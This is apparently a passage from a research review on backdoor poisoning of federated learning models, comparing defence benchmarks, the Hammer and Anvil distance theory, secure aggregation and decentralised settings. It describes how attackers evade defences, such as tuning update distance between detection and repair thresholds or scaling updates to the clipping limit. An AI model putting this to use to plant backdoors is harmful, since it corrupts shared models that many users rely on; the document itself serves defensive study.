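Neither benchmark tests pruning. Dao and colleagues mention Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning as options for a server that has clean data, but the server in their benchmark has none. All 17 FLPoison defences act on the clients' updates or on how the server combines them. Independent evidence on pruning in federated models therefore still comes mainly from researchers who were promoting an attack or a different defence.

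Abad and colleagues reviewed work on centrally trained models and did not rerun Fine-Pruning either. Their findings about other defences are still reason for caution, because about 73% of the 183 papers they reviewed tested their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only 58% considered an attacker who knew about the defence.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments using each defence's default settings. Several defences that repaired models trained on small pictures destroyed accuracy on ImageNet. When they repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. The pruning results in earlier sections often come from one to three training runs on small pictures, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

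### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a general account of why single defences fail. They describe an attack by one number, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

δ = ‖average honest update − average malicious update‖

Both averages are expected values. Defences that reject unusual updates or limit their influence work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out. Defences that repair the model afterwards work best when δ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor takes little retraining to remove.

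The first kind of defence stops every attack above some distance δ₁, and the second kind removes every backdoor below some distance δ₂. An attacker who faces both can succeed only between δ₂ and δ₁. For example, if the server rejects everything beyond a distance of 5 and can repair anything below 3, the attacker aims for 4. If a better repair method works up to a distance of 6, the attacker has no safe distance left.

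Fenaux and colleagues conclude that combining two defences of the same kind adds little. They count fine-tuning and pruning as such a pair, since both repair the model. They argue, but did not test, that an attacker can defeat the pair by enlarging its updates until removing the backdoor would ruin the model.

Their own repair method fine-tunes the shared model on 2,000 clean images held by the server, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The step size starts high, and the server limits the size of each gradient because the weights often grew out of control without a limit. They paired this method with several existing defences and tested each pair against an attacker who knows the defence and its settings and sees every honest update before sending malicious ones. Up to eight of the 20 clients were malicious.

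| Defence | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

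Multi-Metrics scores each client by several kinds of distance from the others and keeps the most typical 30%. One attacker was also enough to defeat the fine-tuning when it was used on its own.

The improvement in the first three rows is large, especially against such a well-informed attacker. Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated because attack success stayed below 50%, but a trigger that works a third of the time would still be dangerous in most uses. Accuracy was also five to ten points below the 84.6% that an undefended model reached with eight attackers.

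The three combinations held the attack success rate to between 3% and 4% against ordinary Neurotoxin with eight malicious clients. This is the strongest result against Neurotoxin in the independent tests, though it doesn't show whether detection or repair kept the rate low.

The theory's reliance on distance is a weakness for hidden subnetworks, because a distance does not show which weights an update changes. In the toy example, clean fine-tuning had no direct effect on a unit that was silent on clean inputs, however small the change that created it. To remove every small change, a repair would have to reach such units indirectly, perhaps through the high step size at the start. None of the attacks in the experiments tried to put a small change specifically into silent units.

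### Experiments and production systems

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, questioned whether poisoning research applied to production systems. They observed that the real impact of compromised clients on such systems was not well understood, and set out to list the possible threat models and attacker capabilities. They focused on untargeted poisoning, the plain sabotage described at the start, so their conclusions do not automatically apply to backdoors.

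Later benchmarks have made some conditions more realistic. BackFed selects clients at random and includes datasets in which each client is a real writer or social media user. Its models have fewer than 20 million parameters, a reasonable size for phones but far smaller than the language models in the previous section. Lian, Zeng and Wang propose that papers report how many malicious updates reached the model and how much weight those updates carried, as well as how many clients the attacker controlled.

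The share of compromised clients has changed less. The last row below covers the Japanese keyboard model from the first section, whose share of compromised phones is unknown.

| System | Clients | Clients per round | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackFed, photographs | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| BackFed, Reddit comments | 83,293 | 100 | 10% |
| BackFed, tweets | 660,120 | 50 | 10% |
| Hammer and Anvil | 20 | 20 | up to 40% |
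| Google's Japanese keyboard | 8.5 million | 6,500 | unknown |

Ten per cent of clients is ten in the first row and about 66,000 in the third. For the keyboard, it would be 850,000 phones. An attacker with about 1,300 phones would have one in each round on average. If all phones were weighted equally, that phone would contribute 1/6,500 of the average update, compared with a tenth in the photograph test. The attacker would have to enlarge the phone's update 650 times to make up the difference, and norm clipping would prevent that.

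The server seldom selects the same phone twice, so an attacker would need many different phones to attack in 40 consecutive rounds, as in the main Neurotoxin experiment. These would probably hold different data, unless the attacker gave them all the same poisoned set. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clients and a fixed share of malicious clients may not reflect real deployments, where clients come and go unpredictably.

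An attacker is much better placed in a small consortium, because one dishonest hospital among 20 is 5% of the membership and may take part in every round. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, a single client defeated norm clipping with a success rate of 90.5%. Their attacker had more information than a hospital normally would, but this attack requires knowing only the limit on update size, since it scales its update up to that limit.

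All of these results come from simulations. The FLPoison paper lists Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank as real applications of federated learning, but it illustrates the consequences of a backdoor with a hypothetical self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. The tests on four software platforms described earlier were closer to real use, but they did not involve a live service either.

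### When the server cannot see the updates

In both benchmarks, the server can read every client's update. Secure aggregation, the cryptographic protocol introduced in the first section, reveals only the combined result. If four clients each change a weight by 0.1, the total is 0.4. The total is also 0.4 if one client changes the weight by 0.4 and the other three leave it unchanged. The median change is 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but a server that sees only the total cannot calculate the median or tell that one client made the entire change.

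The table sorts defences by the information they need.

| What the server needs | Defences | Usable with ordinary secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| every individual update | Krum, median, trimming, FLAME, Multi-Metrics, BackdoorIndicator, FedUP, FedSurrogate | no |
| proof that each update is within a size limit | norm clipping | yes, with an added proof |
| only totals | client voting on units to prune | yes, with a check on each vote |
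| only the shared model | fine-tuning and pruning with clean data, pruning sensitive channels, TrojanDam's extra training | yes |
| nothing, because clients act | noise added by honest clients to low-curvature weights | yes |

The proof in the second row is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client show the server that its update is small enough without revealing the update. Fenaux and colleagues note that such proofs are efficient for norm clipping, which makes norm clipping attractive for use with secure aggregation. A malicious client can still submit an update as large as the limit allows.

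The three combined defences that withstood eight malicious clients all compare individual updates, so a server using secure aggregation could not run them without new cryptography. It could combine clipping with fine-tuning on clean data. That combination kept the highest accuracy in the table, but four malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break it.

Removing the server creates a related problem. In decentralised learning, each participant exchanges updates with a few neighbours, so nobody sees all of them. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attacker among 16 participants pushed average attack success above 60%, and above 80% among its direct neighbours. The proposed defence has each participant try to reconstruct a trigger from the updates it receives and compare the result with what the sender's other neighbours found. A real backdoor tends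 to produce the same pattern for everybody, while honest updates produce inconsistent ones. This defence cut attack success from over 70% to below 7%, but it requires participants to read their neighbours' updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.
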